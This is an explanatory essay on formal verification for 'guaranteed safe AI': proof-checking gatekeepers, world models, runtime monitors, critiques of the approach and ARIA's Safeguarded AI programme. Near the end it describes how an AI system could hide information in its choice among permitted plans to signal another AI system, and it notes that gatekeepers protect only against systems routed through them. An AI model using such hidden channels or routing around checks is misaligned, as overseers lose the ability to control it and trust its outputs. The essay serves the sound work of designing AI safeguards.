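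Mitra's team has proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) is a case study of camera-based landing. In early 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing had found in simulations that the method improved an aircraft's alignment before landing, and planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane.

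The method suits errors that engineers can measure as a distance or an angle. It could also help a refund agent that reads amounts from photographed receipts. If the agent's readings are never wrong by more than 5 dollars, it can keep every refund below 1,000 dollars by refusing any reading of 995 dollars or more. The forged approval allows no such margin, because the message is either genuine or not. A customer who wants the money will also look for the cases that the agent gets wrong.

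### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems far more capable than a refund agent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an architecture with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
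- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the refund agent, these would be the model of the plan and its surroundings, the constraint C1, and the model checker.

Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had made a similar proposal in 2023. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro explains that he does not expect anyone to verify a large language model itself. He would put a small trusted program, a gatekeeper, between the AI system and the world. The system would have to supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper would let the solution take effect only after checking the proof. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to be as capable as the system it controls.

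In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are. To show that proofs about learned behaviour are possible, he describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method converted the learned algorithm into Python code, and the verifier Dafny proved that the code works for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. Addition is also easier to specify than "a deserved refund" because it has an exact definition.

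### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In a 2024 critique quoted by Ammann, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers verified the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson expects the same limit to apply to the most serious dangers from AI, because these involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can describe or measure in enough detail.

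Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for everything that can happen. For example, it might represent a temperature only as being below 50 degrees. The three-state version of the refund plan worked the same way, by permitting every sequence of the full plan and some extra ones.

This meets the requirement for an exact model, but engineers still have to know that the model leaves nothing out. A program can confirm this for the two refund plans by comparing the automata, but it can't compare a model with a human body. For that, engineers have to rely on measurements, as they do for perception contracts, and these may miss a case that matters.

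Dickson also complains that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who later joined ARIA's programme, answers that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This claim is more modest, but the limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. In the refund example, a more hesitant language model was enough to break the limit.

The dispute is clearest for machines that make DNA. Ammann suggests that one could prove a virus harmless by examining every protein it codes for and showing that none can get the virus into a human cell. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is too hard for current technology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even a perfect version would cover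 only infection by viruses, and a DNA sequence can also code for a toxin.

In Omohundro's version, a safety board lists the permitted sequences, and the machine must refuse to make any other. Software can enforce this rule without predicting what a sequence does in the body. The proof then guarantees that an AI system can't get the machine to make a sequence the board has never seen. It doesn't show that the listed sequences are harmless, because that depends on the board.

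The same division runs through the other examples:

| Constraint | What the proof has to describe | Strongest realistic result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays without a signed approval | Software and signatures | A proof, if the keys stay secret |
| The DNA machine makes only listed sequences | Software and the machine's hardware | A proof about the software, plus inspection of the machine |
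| The car stays in its lane | Motion and camera errors | A proof that holds within a measured error bound |
| The agent pays only customers who deserve it | Whether customers tell the truth | An estimate from audits |
| Nobody comes to harm from the DNA | Biology and people's intentions | An estimate |

Dickson's objection is convincing for the last two rows and weak for the first. Ammann largely accepts this division. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that supporters cite such closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful AI in general to show that it is important. This is a fair complaint about any claim that proofs alone could make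 a general-purpose AI system safe, but it doesn't count against proving narrower rules.

He also argues that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because every proof in the table depends on assumptions, and a monitor can show that one of them has failed.

Dickson predicts that guarantees will cover only short periods, but monitoring can sometimes make a short guarantee enough. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs a system while a simpler one stands by. Before each step, a verifier looks about two steps ahead and checks that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If not, the simpler controller takes over. A short guarantee is enough here because the system renews it continually. This could work for a power grid, but not for an agent that might e-mail out a customer's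 medical records, because a backup controller can't recall the e-mail.

A proof also does not determine which of the permitted solutions an AI system will choose. If 1,024 plans satisfy a specification, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information (log₂ 1,024), perhaps to another AI system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that solution or decline to answer. That may be possible for a mathematical puzzle, but a reply to an angry customer has many acceptable versions.

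### What the research had produced by 2026

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the main public test of the proposal. In 2025, it funded nine teams to seek quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the necessary abilities. In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects worth £22 million.

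ARIA attributes both changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that modelling physical systems failed. But they mean the programme will provide less evidence on Dickson's main objection. The team on one of the surviving projects, which covers pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their work, but ARIA does not claim to have guaranteed the safety of any supply chain in operation.

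The 2026 thesis also concedes that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper protects only against AI systems that have to go through it. ARIA had originally assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous systems openly available, but it now says events have disproved this.

The results for software are much stronger. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert red teams could not break. Language models are now making such proofs easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications that tested ordinary language models in three systems for writing verified programs. The models wrote code with a proof for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

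Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a more realistic case. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable because it covers every possible file, but the specification doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a program that left every file at its full size would also satisfy it.

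ARIA's cybersecurity call sets out eight-week cycles, starting in September 2026. Each team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the last week is for review. If an attack succeeds against a component with a correct proof, the teams will have to work out which assumption failed.
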